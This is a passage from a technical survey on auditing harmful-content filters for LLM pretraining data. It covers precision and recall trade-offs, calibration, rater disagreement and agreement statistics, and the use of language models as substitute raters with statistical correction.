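Anthropic's experimental filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons scored even higher, but those scores are not based on human labels. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions and 0.94 for a small fine-tuned model. Only the small model was efficient enough to run on all the training text.

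Since they had no labelled documents, they generated some. For harmless documents, Claude answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For harmful ones, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful answered questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons. Every test document was a model's answer to an exam question, labelled according to which exam the question came from. A web crawl, by contrast, contains forum threads, patents, scanned manuals and news stories, many of which mix harmless chemistry with a few dangerous lines.

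The Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier had the highest F1 score, but when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step, the filter no longer made trained models worse at weapons questions and even made them slightly better. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

Precision also falls as harmful text becomes rarer, as described in the section on calibration. If the small model had a precision and recall of 94% on a test set that was half harmful, its precision would fall to about 1.5% in a crawl where one document in 1,000 is harmful. A stricter threshold would raise precision, but the synthetic test cannot show by how much.

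The team also read samples of flagged text and found that they contained the kind of information it wanted to remove. This checks precision directly on real data, but not recall, and the paper doesn't report how many documents the team read or what share were correctly flagged. The models trained on the filtered data provide better evidence. Their accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing gives 25%), with no significant drop on the other tests. The filter evidently removed something that helps with weapons questions, but how much harmless text it also removed is unknown.

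A small amount of manual checking can be very effective when it is well targeted. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe an early example in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They wanted to block adult and malicious websites with a public list of 4.6 million web domains, originally compiled for universities. They first ran the list on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). They then inspected by hand every address with more than 4,000 matches, which was at most about 1,500 addresses.

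The team found blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites on the blocklist. Fewer than 100 domains were there by mistake, but they were large enough to account for a significant part of the blocked pages. The team removed them from the list before building the dataset. This resembles the advice in the section on sampling to treat the largest sites separately. Checking the largest sites quickly finds the mistakes that block the most pages, but it does not show whether smaller sites were blocked by mistake or which adult sites are missing from the list.

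### Low precision as a choice

Developers can respond to findings of low precision by saying they chose it. If a harmful document does much more damage in the training data than a harmless one does good, it makes sense to discard many harmless documents to remove one harmful one.

Let p be the probability that a document is harmful, given its score. Let c_keep be the cost of keeping a harmful document and c_remove the cost of losing a benign one. Keeping the document has an expected cost of p × c_keep, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_remove. Removal is cheaper when

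p × c_keep > (1 − p) × c_remove,

which is the same as

p > c_remove / (c_remove + c_keep).

If keeping a harmful document is as bad as losing a benign one, the developer should remove documents that are more likely harmful than not. If it is nine times as bad, the developer should remove documents whose probability of being harmful is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. In the one-billion-document crawl from the section on sampling, people found 0.2%, 4%, 30% and 80% of the documents in the four score bands to be harmful. The rule recommends the following for that crawl.

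| Cost of keeping a harmful document, relative to losing a benign one | Remove if the probability of harm exceeds | Bands to remove | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Highest | 80% | 34% |
| 9 times | 10% | High and highest | 40% | 84% |
| 30 times | 3.2% | Low, high and highest | 22% | 92% |

A precision of 22% can therefore be right for one developer and a serious error for another. Removing the lowest band too, which would mean removing the whole crawl, would make sense only if keeping a harmful document were more than 499 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

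The rule applies to each document or narrow band of scores, while precision is an average over everything the filter removes. In the last row, precision is 22%, but only 4% of the documents in the low band are harmful. An auditor should look at the calibration curve near the threshold, where the doubtful cases are, to see whether the threshold suits how the developer weighs wrongly removing a document against wrongly keeping one.

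In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) wanted to keep medical knowledge out of small models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They had a language model label 50,000 documents as medical or not, then trained a classifier on some of them. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the filter would have left 15% of medical documents in the training data. They considered this too many, since a model can learn a good deal from even a few, and lowered the threshold until the filter removed a fifth of all tokens. The filter then caught 99% of medical documents, with a precision of 0.45.

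Based on Glarou and Jaggi's figures, only about one in seven of the extra documents that the lower threshold removed was medical. They therefore lost about six other documents for each additional medical one they removed, which is reasonable only if keeping a medical document is at least six times as bad as losing a non-medical one.

In addition to filtering, they trained their models to get worse at predicting some of the removed text. To select this text, they applied a second, much higher threshold to the same scores, because unlearning a benign document does more harm than leaving it out. This threshold had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51. The precision and recall figures measure agreement with a language model's labels, which had an F1 of 0.89 on 300 documents that the researchers labelled by hand.

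Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also used medicine as a stand-in. They found that even a low-quality classifier could filter very effectively if they lowered its threshold to increase recall and trained the model with enough computing power.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. The researchers used a keyword filter to try to remove nearly all negative portrayals of AI from the training data. The filter flagged any document that contained certain words, such as "transformer" or "OpenAI", or certain combinations of words, such as "robot" with "dangerous". It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, including a news report about a public discussion of military ethics at a university, and presumably many pages about electrical transformers.

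Tice and colleagues aimed to catch all 230 documents about misbehaving AI in a set they had labelled themselves, while flagging less than 10% of the data. Perfect recall on documents the filter was designed to catch is weak evidence of how well it would catch new ones, especially as many came from searches for science-fiction terms and from collections of writing on AI safety. Losing the harmless documents that the filter also flagged had little effect on average benchmark performance. The team replaced the flagged text by repeating other documents, and the model's mean score on seven benchmarks after further training was 0.48, against 0.49 without the filter. They still consider the filter probably unsuitable for production.

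A second filtering stage can recover some of the documents that the first would remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that a blocklist for text related to biological weapons removed 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of pretraining. When a classifier reviewed the documents the blocklist had flagged, the filter removed only 4.96%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many harmful documents the classifier let back in.

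### When the reply fails

The reply does not fully answer the 2026 audit. The two students had already weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, so their 88.5% figure does not simply measure how much flagged text is harmless. A developer who defends the filters has to argue that the students weighed these harms wrongly. They may have, since a student reading one sentence may not consider what a model could learn from millions like it.

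Low precision is a deliberate choice only if the developer knows what the scores mean. The rule requires a probability, which an uncalibrated score does not provide. If a developer removes everything with a score above 0.1, believing that 10% of documents at that score are harmful, and the real share is 1%, the filter removes 99 benign documents for each harmful one at that score, not nine. A word list has no scores at all, and the two classifiers in the 2026 audit used their default thresholds. Their low precision may suit a developer's priorities, but only by luck. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also found low precision in its audit, but it gives no figure for recall, so readers can't tell what share of the harmful text the filtering removed.

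The rule also assumes that losing any benign document does the same harm, which is wrong when the mistakes fall mostly on one kind of text. In the crawl of one billion documents, the filter flags 30 million benign ones. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of the crawl, or 10 million documents. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the dialect loses about 3% of its documents, which would hardly affect a model. If a fifth of the mistakes fall on the dialect, it loses 60%. The filter's precision is 40% in both cases. A single value of c_remove for the whole crawl can't account for this difference, because the first few documents lost from a group are easy to replace with similar ones, while each further loss does more harm as the group becomes scarce.

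The medical filter in *DETER* shows a milder version of the problem. Filtering hardly changed how well the models did on general questions, but at every model size it made them clearly worse at biology, which Glarou and Jaggi wanted to preserve. Some of this loss was unavoidable because medical documents also contain biology. But the non-medical documents that a medical filter removes are likely to be those most similar to medical ones, so the filter probably removed a larger share of biology documents than of other non-medical documents.

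A developer can respond by estimating the probability of harm separately for each group and setting a higher value of c_remove where text is scarce. The developer can also remove less of each document, so that a wrong decision deletes a few words instead of the whole page. Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Removing only the tokens reduced medical knowledge just as much but did less damage to biology knowledge.

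## What counts as agreement when the raters disagree?

The two students who read flagged sentences for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* gave opposite answers on 15% of them, so no filter could match both answers on any of those sentences. An auditor can correct the label if one student misread the sentence, but not if the two hold different views about sex work, because then neither has made a mistake.

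### Why raters split

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that problems that look similar need different solutions. The table applies most of their categories to web pages.

| Cause of the split | Example | Does more training help? | Do more raters help? | What else helps |
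|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired rater marks a news report about a murder as a threat | Yes | Yes, if the slips are scattered | Feedback, or dropping the rater |
| Vague rubric | The rubric bans "adult content" and the page is about sex education | Only once the rubric has an answer | No | Rewriting the rubric |
| Missing context | A sentence contains a slur, and nothing shows who wrote it | No | No | Showing the whole page and its source |
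| Different values or experience | A page advertises escorts | It can make the answers uniform, but not the opinions | They measure the split but do not end it | Deciding whose view should count |

The slur example comes from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026). Some groups have reclaimed words that others use to insult them, so whether a sentence is hateful can depend on its author.

Disagreement between raters is not always due to carelessness. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many raters' work and refusing to pay them, although the instructions or the data were the more likely problem. For offensive language, a study summarised in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) found that differences of opinion were the main cause of disagreement.

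One way to distinguish careless raters from those with firm opinions is to give them some of the same documents again a few weeks later. Raters with firm opinions will usually repeat their earlier answers, while careless raters will often contradict them. This check takes little work but is very rarely reported. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that reported it, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language processing. Nobody has settled how long the gap between ratings should be.

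In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how a rubric affects agreement. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the group that went by personal feelings, any two members agreed on 73.9% of posts on average. Agreement was 93.7% in the group given detailed guidelines, but only 72.5% in the group given just a short definition of hate speech. Raters with a one-paragraph rubric may therefore be giving their personal opinions while appearing to apply a policy.

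High agreement does not show that the labels are right, since raters can all misread a rubric in the same way.

### Computing kappa, and misreading it

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Chance agreement, P_e, is how often two raters would agree if they labeled at random but kept their usual rates. If each removes half the documents, they would both remove a quarter and both keep a quarter by chance, so P_e is 50%. With 85% observed agreement, kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If each removes one document in six, P_e rises to (1/6)² + (5/6)², or 72%, and the same 85% gives a kappa of 0.46. The two students' published figures are 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.46, so each probably removed about one sentence in six.

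In every row of the next table, two raters agree on 85% of 1,000 documents. The last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| Share each rater removes | Both remove | Both keep | Split | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 425 | 150 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 16.7% | 92 | 758 | 150 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 25 | 825 | 150 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 7.5% | 0 | 850 | 150 | −0.08 | 0.83 |

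This fall in kappa, which statisticians call a paradox, is useful information when evaluating a harm filter. In the second row, when one rater removes a document, the other also removes it only 55% of the time. In the last row, the raters never agree on a removal; they agree only on harmless pages.

Comparing kappas from samples with different prevalence can mislead. Suppose two raters each recognise 90% of harmful pages, wrongly mark 3% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. On a sample that is half harmful, they agree on 88% of pages and kappa is 0.76. On a crawl where 1% of pages are harmful, the same raters agree on 94% and kappa is 0.20. The kappa from an audit that oversamples harmful or disputed text therefore applies to that sample, not to the crawl.

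Kappa also has sampling error, which *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting. For the students' 500 sentences, this error is roughly ±0.11, even if the sentences are independent.

AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters remove. The estimate shrinks as removals become rare, so AC1 stays high. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same set of psychiatric diagnoses. A common verbal scale would label the first value "moderate" agreement and the second "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale for AC1 because it was made for kappa.

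AC1 is preferable for measuring how consistently raters label a lopsided sample as a whole, including the easy majority. It is a poor choice for checking whether they recognise the rare class, as the last row of the table shows.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. It allows any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 5. This makes it the natural choice for a rubric from 0 to 5 when each page gets three raters out of a pool of 15. With yes-or-no labels, it depends on prevalence much as kappa does.

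For two raters with complete yes-or-no labels, alpha approximately equals Cohen's kappa only if both raters remove about the same share of documents, though James describes the two measures as equivalent. Alpha calculates chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's own removal rate. If one rater removes 30% of a large sample and the other removes a third of those documents and no others, kappa is 0.41 and alpha is about 0.38.

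When two raters give yes-or-no labels, readers can calculate all three coefficients if the auditor publishes four counts: the number of documents that both raters remove, that both keep, that only the first removes, and that only the second removes.

### How high can a filter score?

A filter can agree with raters more often than raters agree with one another, though people often assume it can't. Suppose 80% of raters would remove each document in some set. Two random raters agree if both remove a document (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both keep it (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree 68% of the time. A filter that removes everything agrees with a random rater 80% of the time.

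In general, if a share p of raters would remove a document, two random raters agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

A filter gives one answer per document, so the best it can do is side with the majority. It then agrees with a random rater with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. When p is at least one half, the filter's lead over a second human is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p).

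This is never negative. It is zero when raters are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when three quarters of them agree. By symmetry, the same holds for documents that most people would keep.

A filter that beats human agreement in this way does so only because it always matches the majority judgment, while a random rater in the example gives the minority judgment one time in five. The higher score doesn't come from detecting anything that people missed. If the dissenting 20% are always the same people, the filter never agrees with them.

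The true ceiling for a mixed set of documents is the average size of the majority. Human agreement alone does not determine it, but does limit it. If random raters agree on a share A of documents, the ceiling lies between A and

(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If two raters give the same keep-or-discard label to 85% of documents, the highest agreement a filter can expect with a single rater is between 85% and 92%. It is 85% if every document is either unanimous or evenly split, and 92% if raters split in the same proportion on every document.

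Comparing the filter with the majority label from a few raters can mislead, because a small panel's majority may differ from the wider majority. If 80% of people would remove a document, most of a random panel of three will agree with them 90% of the time. If 60% would remove it, that falls to 65%, and the panel would need about 65 raters to match the wider majority 95% of the time. A filter that always matched the wider majority would therefore be marked wrong on many documents that divide people this closely.

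Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed the effect with a trained model in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They simulated two raters who followed the same rule but answered partly at random, and trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of their labels. The raters had a kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the classifier's average kappa with them was 0.35, because training had averaged out much of the randomness. The advantage could disappear when the classifier lacked information that the raters used, as could well happen with a real filter that reads only the start of a long page.

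The choice of comparison can also make a filter look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task on which a classifier's AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test properly counted labels from people outside the majority.

### Who disagrees about what

Most studies of raters' backgrounds used social media posts, comments or chatbot conversations. Web pages are longer, and it is often less obvious who is speaking, so the figures from these studies may not apply to a web crawl.

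Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested how context affects ratings of 1,351 tweets. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the tweets under three conditions, giving each tweet five ratings per condition. With no information about the author, workers rated tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when workers saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when the task asked them to think about the author's likely race.

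Some of the disagreement about dialect therefore comes from missing context, which an auditor can supply. But three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. A classifier had also inferred each tweet's dialect from its words, so the dialect information could be wrong.

The wording of the question mattered too. Without the extra information, workers called the same tweets offensive to themselves in only 26.9% of ratings. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rating AI-generated images agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves.

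*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) looked at the raters' beliefs. In one part of the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between raters. The raters' race made less difference. Black raters gave these posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59.

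In the other part, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the raters' own race made no significant difference to their ratings of these posts in either part. This suggests that recruiting Black raters would not be enough to prevent harsh ratings of the dialect. However, the first part used only five posts in the dialect, and the second used an automatic detector to identify such posts.

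For chatbot conversations, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has the most ratings per item. In one set, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers then dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In another, people in the United States and India gave each of 990 conversations 60 to 70 ratings.

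The crowd's majority verdict differed from an expert's on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert alone judged 30% of the conversations unsafe, while the crowd alone judged 4% unsafe. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so this gap may partly reflect a difference between policy and ordinary opinion. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error.

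*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for the DICES data and 0.27 for a much larger collection of toxicity ratings. Raters' demographics did little to predict how they rated the DICES conversations, but age in particular helped predict ratings in the larger collection.

Raters from outside a targeted group can be harsher or more lenient than its members, depending on the group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members did to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content targeting Asians. An auditor therefore cannot correct for the difference by shifting all outsiders' scores in the same direction.

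Newer work also treats demographic groups as rough proxies. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites findings that raters' moral values and rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics, although both are costly to measure. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (November 2026) models disagreement within groups as well as between them, and reports better predictions on two toxicity datasets. In an audit, asking raters a few questions about their attitudes, as Sap and Swayamdipta's team did with shortened scales for 173 raters, may explain more of their disagreement than adding another demographic category.

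### One contested page

In a hypothetical audit, 100 people are asked whether to remove a personal essay from the training data. Its author is a lesbian who uses an old slur for lesbians with affection. Of the 90 raters who are not lesbians, 54 say yes, as does one of the ten who are. The table shows the results of five ways of handling these ratings.

| Method | Result for the essay | Main weakness |
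|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Removed, by 55 votes to 45 | The view of nine in ten lesbian raters changes nothing |
| Full distribution | A removal share of 55%, which the developer can compare with any threshold | It does not show who objects |
| Results by group | 60% of other raters would remove it, against 10% of lesbian raters | It needs many raters from each group and leaves the decision open |
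| Chosen jury, half of it lesbian | Probably kept, since about 35% of jurors would remove it | Whoever assigns the seats can decide the outcome |
| Harm of keeping and harm of removing | A list of reasons on each side, such as spreading the slur or losing a first-person account | Someone still has to weigh the reasons |

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), OpenAI's account of its content moderation system, acknowledges that majority votes can conflict with preserving minority opinions. The full distribution of ratings at least records that raters disagree about the essay. A developer could also use it to include the essay less often in training instead of removing it, just as some developers repeat high-scoring text.

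Reporting results separately by group explains the split, but ten raters are too few for a precise estimate. One of the ten lesbian raters wanted the essay removed, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 45% among lesbians, and the uncertainty would be greater for a smaller group. Separate results also suggest that the group has a single opinion, even though this rater disagreed with the rest.

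Gordon and colleagues developed the jury method for cases that require a single verdict. They train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new text. The developer then decides which kinds of people the jury should include. The program repeatedly draws raters who match that description, predicts their labels, and combines the results into one verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the juries implied by the original dataset, and the change altered 14% of the verdicts. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. In the essay example, giving lesbians two of the 12 seats instead of six would raise the expected share of jurors voting for removal from 35% to 52%, close to an even split. The jurors' votes are also a model's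 predictions, so a filter that matches them may not match any person's judgment.

The harm questions are slower, but they can show why raters disagree. A rater who wants the essay removed because "it insults lesbians" has probably missed who wrote it, and might answer differently after seeing the author's biography. A rater who understands the joke but does not want a model to learn the word really disagrees. The two students answered such questions about their sentences, and the researchers grouped 16 of the answers as reasons to keep first-person testimony.

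### One policy or many views

Röttger and colleagues think anyone collecting labels should choose in advance between applying one policy and surveying what people believe. A dataset that does neither properly doesn't clearly show people's opinions or give a model a consistent rule to follow.

The argument for a single policy is that a filter has to do something with every page, and a written policy makes those decisions consistent. Outsiders can read it and object to it. Disagreement also becomes useful for quality control, because a split means that a rater made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. But the guidelines take a lot of writing. Facebook's moderators, for example, worked from 300 pages. No guidelines cover every case, and Sap and Swayamdipta's team point out that some datasets with detailed definitions of toxicity still show a bias against African American English.

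The argument for preserving disagreement is that the policy itself may be wrong, and people who only apply it cannot reveal that. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that the usual practice of minimising differences between raters assumes there is one true label to find. Averaging can remove the most informed answers, such as those from people who know a dialect or are the usual targets of a slur. But a survey of opinion needs dozens or hundreds of raters per document, which is why the study with 641 people covered only 15 posts. It is also harder to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake without a rule to compare answers with.

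One fixed policy seems the better main standard for auditing a filter, because it is fair to hold a developer to a policy it has published. A smaller survey, with many raters per page and no rubric, can then test that policy on the kinds of text where people are most likely to object. In both parts, the auditor should keep every individual label with an anonymous identifier for the rater. This takes almost no extra effort, and later researchers can compute a majority vote from individual labels but cannot recover the labels from the vote.

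## Can a language model stand in for human raters?

One person rating a page a minute would need about ten months of full-time work to rate 100,000 web pages. A large language model is far faster and can apply a long rubric to the whole of each page, which a small filter often cannot. Some models rank pages much as people do, as Ali and colleagues found when choosing their teacher models. But an audit often has to count how many pages are harmful, and a model that ranks pages well can still score them too high, like the teacher model that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz checked.

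### Claude's audit of SafeLM

In August 2026, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reported an audit of a harm classifier, SafeLM, by a language model. The researchers wanted to insert short comments about values into harmful web pages before training a model on them. To find these pages, they ran SafeLM on Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3, and treated every document that scored 3 or more as harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 then re-rated 975 documents that scored 5 and 1,000 that scored 3 or 4.

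| SafeLM score | Share of all documents | Documents that Claude scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (moderate) | 2.7% | 85% |
| 4 (significant) | 1.0% | 98% |
| 5 (severe) | 1.0% | 97.3% |

Of the documents in SafeLM's top class, Claude confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% benign (0 or 1). Typical false positives were domain ownership records (WHOIS lookups), piracy keywords, search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code. SafeLM rarely scored documents too low within this flagged text. Of the 1,000 documents it scored 3 or 4, Claude raised three to severe.

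These figures bound the filter's precision at a threshold of 3. Claude rated 15% of the score-3 documents at 3 or above. For documents scored 4 or 5, the published figures give only a range, because some that Claude lowered may still have scored 3 or more. When each score is weighted by how common it is, Claude agreed with between 10% and 38% of SafeLM's flags.

The developers accepted low precision because a false positive only added an unneeded comment to a harmless page. For one of their comparison models, however, they excluded the flagged text from training, so each false positive removed a harmless document.

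No person rated any of these documents, and Claude rated none of the 95% that the filter scored below 3. If Claude would have rated even 1% of those at 3 or above, the filter's recall would be at most 65%.

SafeLM had not had much human checking before this either. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Pretraining* how they built it. GPT-4o-mini scored FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 using a rubric. The team trained classifiers on 30,000 FineWeb pages and 9,000 toxic texts from the forum 4chan and two datasets of toxic language. Because most of the pages were safe, the team weighted errors on unsafe text 100 times as heavily as errors on safe text when training the larger classifiers, including the type used on Dolma 3. This favours recall and makes false positives likely. They tested the classifiers against more of GPT-4o-mini's scores, which they treated as ground truth. The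 paper calls the training examples "expert-annotated" in one place but elsewhere attributes the annotations to GPT-4.

Some of Claude's disagreement with SafeLM may come from the rubric. In SafeLM's rubric, Maini and colleagues gave the top score, 5, to text that discloses personal information without consent, and WHOIS records can contain a site owner's name and address. They also gave a 5 to text that promotes illegal actions, which might cover piracy keywords. It is unclear from the account of the audit which rubric Claude applied. A person who followed SafeLM's rubric literally might agree with SafeLM's scores on some of these pages, but we would need human ratings to know how many.

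### When two models make the same mistakes

High agreement between two models is weak evidence that either agrees with people, because the models may make the same mistakes. Suppose a teacher model and an auditing model each misjudge 10% of documents. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of documents, and the audit catches 90% of the teacher's mistakes. If they misjudge the same documents, they agree on every document, and the audit catches none of the mistakes.

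In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer to benchmark questions, and the more accurate models did so more often. Choosing an auditor model from another company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

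Adding more model raters may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

These questions had correct answers, so the figures may not carry over to harm ratings. With a yes-or-no label, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the useful measure for an audit is how often they are wrong on the same documents. The poor result of the majority vote suggests that this happens often.

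Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two models apply the same rubric to a document and reach different scores, at least one of them is wrong. Shared errors therefore do little to undermine the low precision found in the SafeLM audit, although a difference in rubrics might. Shared errors would be a bigger problem in an audit of the text that SafeLM passed. If SafeLM and Claude both miss threats in coded slang, Claude would also rate those pages safe.

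The developers took more care with a different model rater, Kimi K2.5, which judged the quality of the inserted comments. They revised its instructions about 50 times, comparing its verdicts with 120 reviews by six of the paper's co-authors. Its kappa with the reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55, though rerunning the same instructions could change kappa by about 0.13. Collecting a similar set of human reviews for Claude's harm ratings would have taken modest extra work.

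### Correcting the model with a human sample

An auditor can measure a model's error on a small sample and correct the result on a much larger one. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. The model rates a large random sample of documents, and both people and the model rate a small one. The estimated prevalence is then

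(model's share, large sample) + (people's share, small sample) − (model's share, small sample).

Suppose a model marks 3.0% of 100,000 documents as harmful. On another 1,000 documents, the model marks 3.2% and people mark 2.1%. The model's share is 1.1 points too high on the small sample, so the corrected estimate is 3.0% − 1.1% = 1.9%.

The method needs no assumption about the model's accuracy, because it uses the human sample to measure the model's bias and remove it from the estimate. But the human sample must be drawn at random from the same collection as the large sample, and the method corrects the model only towards these raters' judgments, including any mistaken ones.

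The gain in precision can be small. Suppose the model in the example wrongly flags 1.3% of the 1,000 documents as harmful and misses a harmful document in another 0.2%. The human labels alone give a standard error of 0.45 percentage points, and the correction reduces it only to 0.39, the same gain as about 360 more human labels would give. The 100,000 model ratings add almost no sampling error, but the correction still depends on about 15 documents on which people and the model disagree. If the model made more mistakes than there were harmful documents, this simple correction would be less precise than the human labels alone.

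A later version avoids this problem by giving the model an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

(λ / U) Σ g(W_j) + (1 / L) Σ (Z_j − λ g(W_j)),

where Z_j is the human rating of document j (1 for harmful, 0 otherwise), g(W_j) is the model's rating, and λ is the weight. The first sum runs over the U documents that only the model rated, and the second over the L documents that people rated too. With λ = 0 the formula ignores the model, and with λ = 1 it is the simple correction. A suitable λ never gives a larger variance than the human labels alone.

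In the example, the best λ is about 0.59. The estimate becomes 2.1% + 0.59 × (3.0% − 3.2%) = 1.98%, and the standard error falls to 0.31 percentage points. Reaching that standard error with human labels alone would take about 2,100 labels instead of 1,000.

When the model has rated far more documents than people have, the most that L human labels can be worth is

L / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's. A correlation of 0.5 makes 1,000 labels worth about 1,330, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth about 5,300. The gain is therefore large only for a very good model. In the example the model and the raters agree on 98.5% of documents, but harmful text is so rare that the correlation is only 0.73.

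The method also works within strata, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites a stratified version by Fisch and colleagues. An auditor can calculate a corrected estimate for each score band, using a separate λ for each, and combine the estimates as in any stratified sample. This lets the auditor rely on the model where it agrees well with people and nearly ignore it elsewhere.

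The method helps less with recall. In the worked example in the section on sampling, the lowest band has 900 million documents, of which people would call 0.2% harmful. Suppose a model marks 0.5% of the band as harmful, including three quarters of the documents people would call harmful. The correlation between the model's labels and human labels is then only 0.47, and 500 human labels combined with the model's are about as informative as 640 human labels alone.

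The auditor would do better to use the model as a second classifier that picks out documents for people to read, as in the section on sampling. If the model rates 100,000 random documents from the band and people then read about 50 of those it marked and 450 of the others, the standard error of the band's estimated prevalence falls from 0.20 to about 0.11 points. Documents that both the filter and the model miss would still be hard to count.

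### Tests for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model is a fair substitute for one more human rater. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 documents.

1. Leave out one rater and record how well that person's label for each document matches the labels from the others.
2. Do the same for the model's label.
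3. Count how often the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the higher cost of human work. The recommended allowance is 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained raters and 20 for experts.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

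On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. None of the ten tasks involved detecting harmful text, and the test has a weakness when harm is rare. If only 2% of documents are harmful, a model that never marks anything will tie with the raters almost every time and pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving more weight to documents with a rare label. In a random sample of 100 documents with two harmful ones, those two would carry half the weight, and by their formula the sample would have an effective size of about eight documents. An auditor who wants to use the test on a harm filter therefore needs a sample with a much higher proportion of harmful documents than the crawl.

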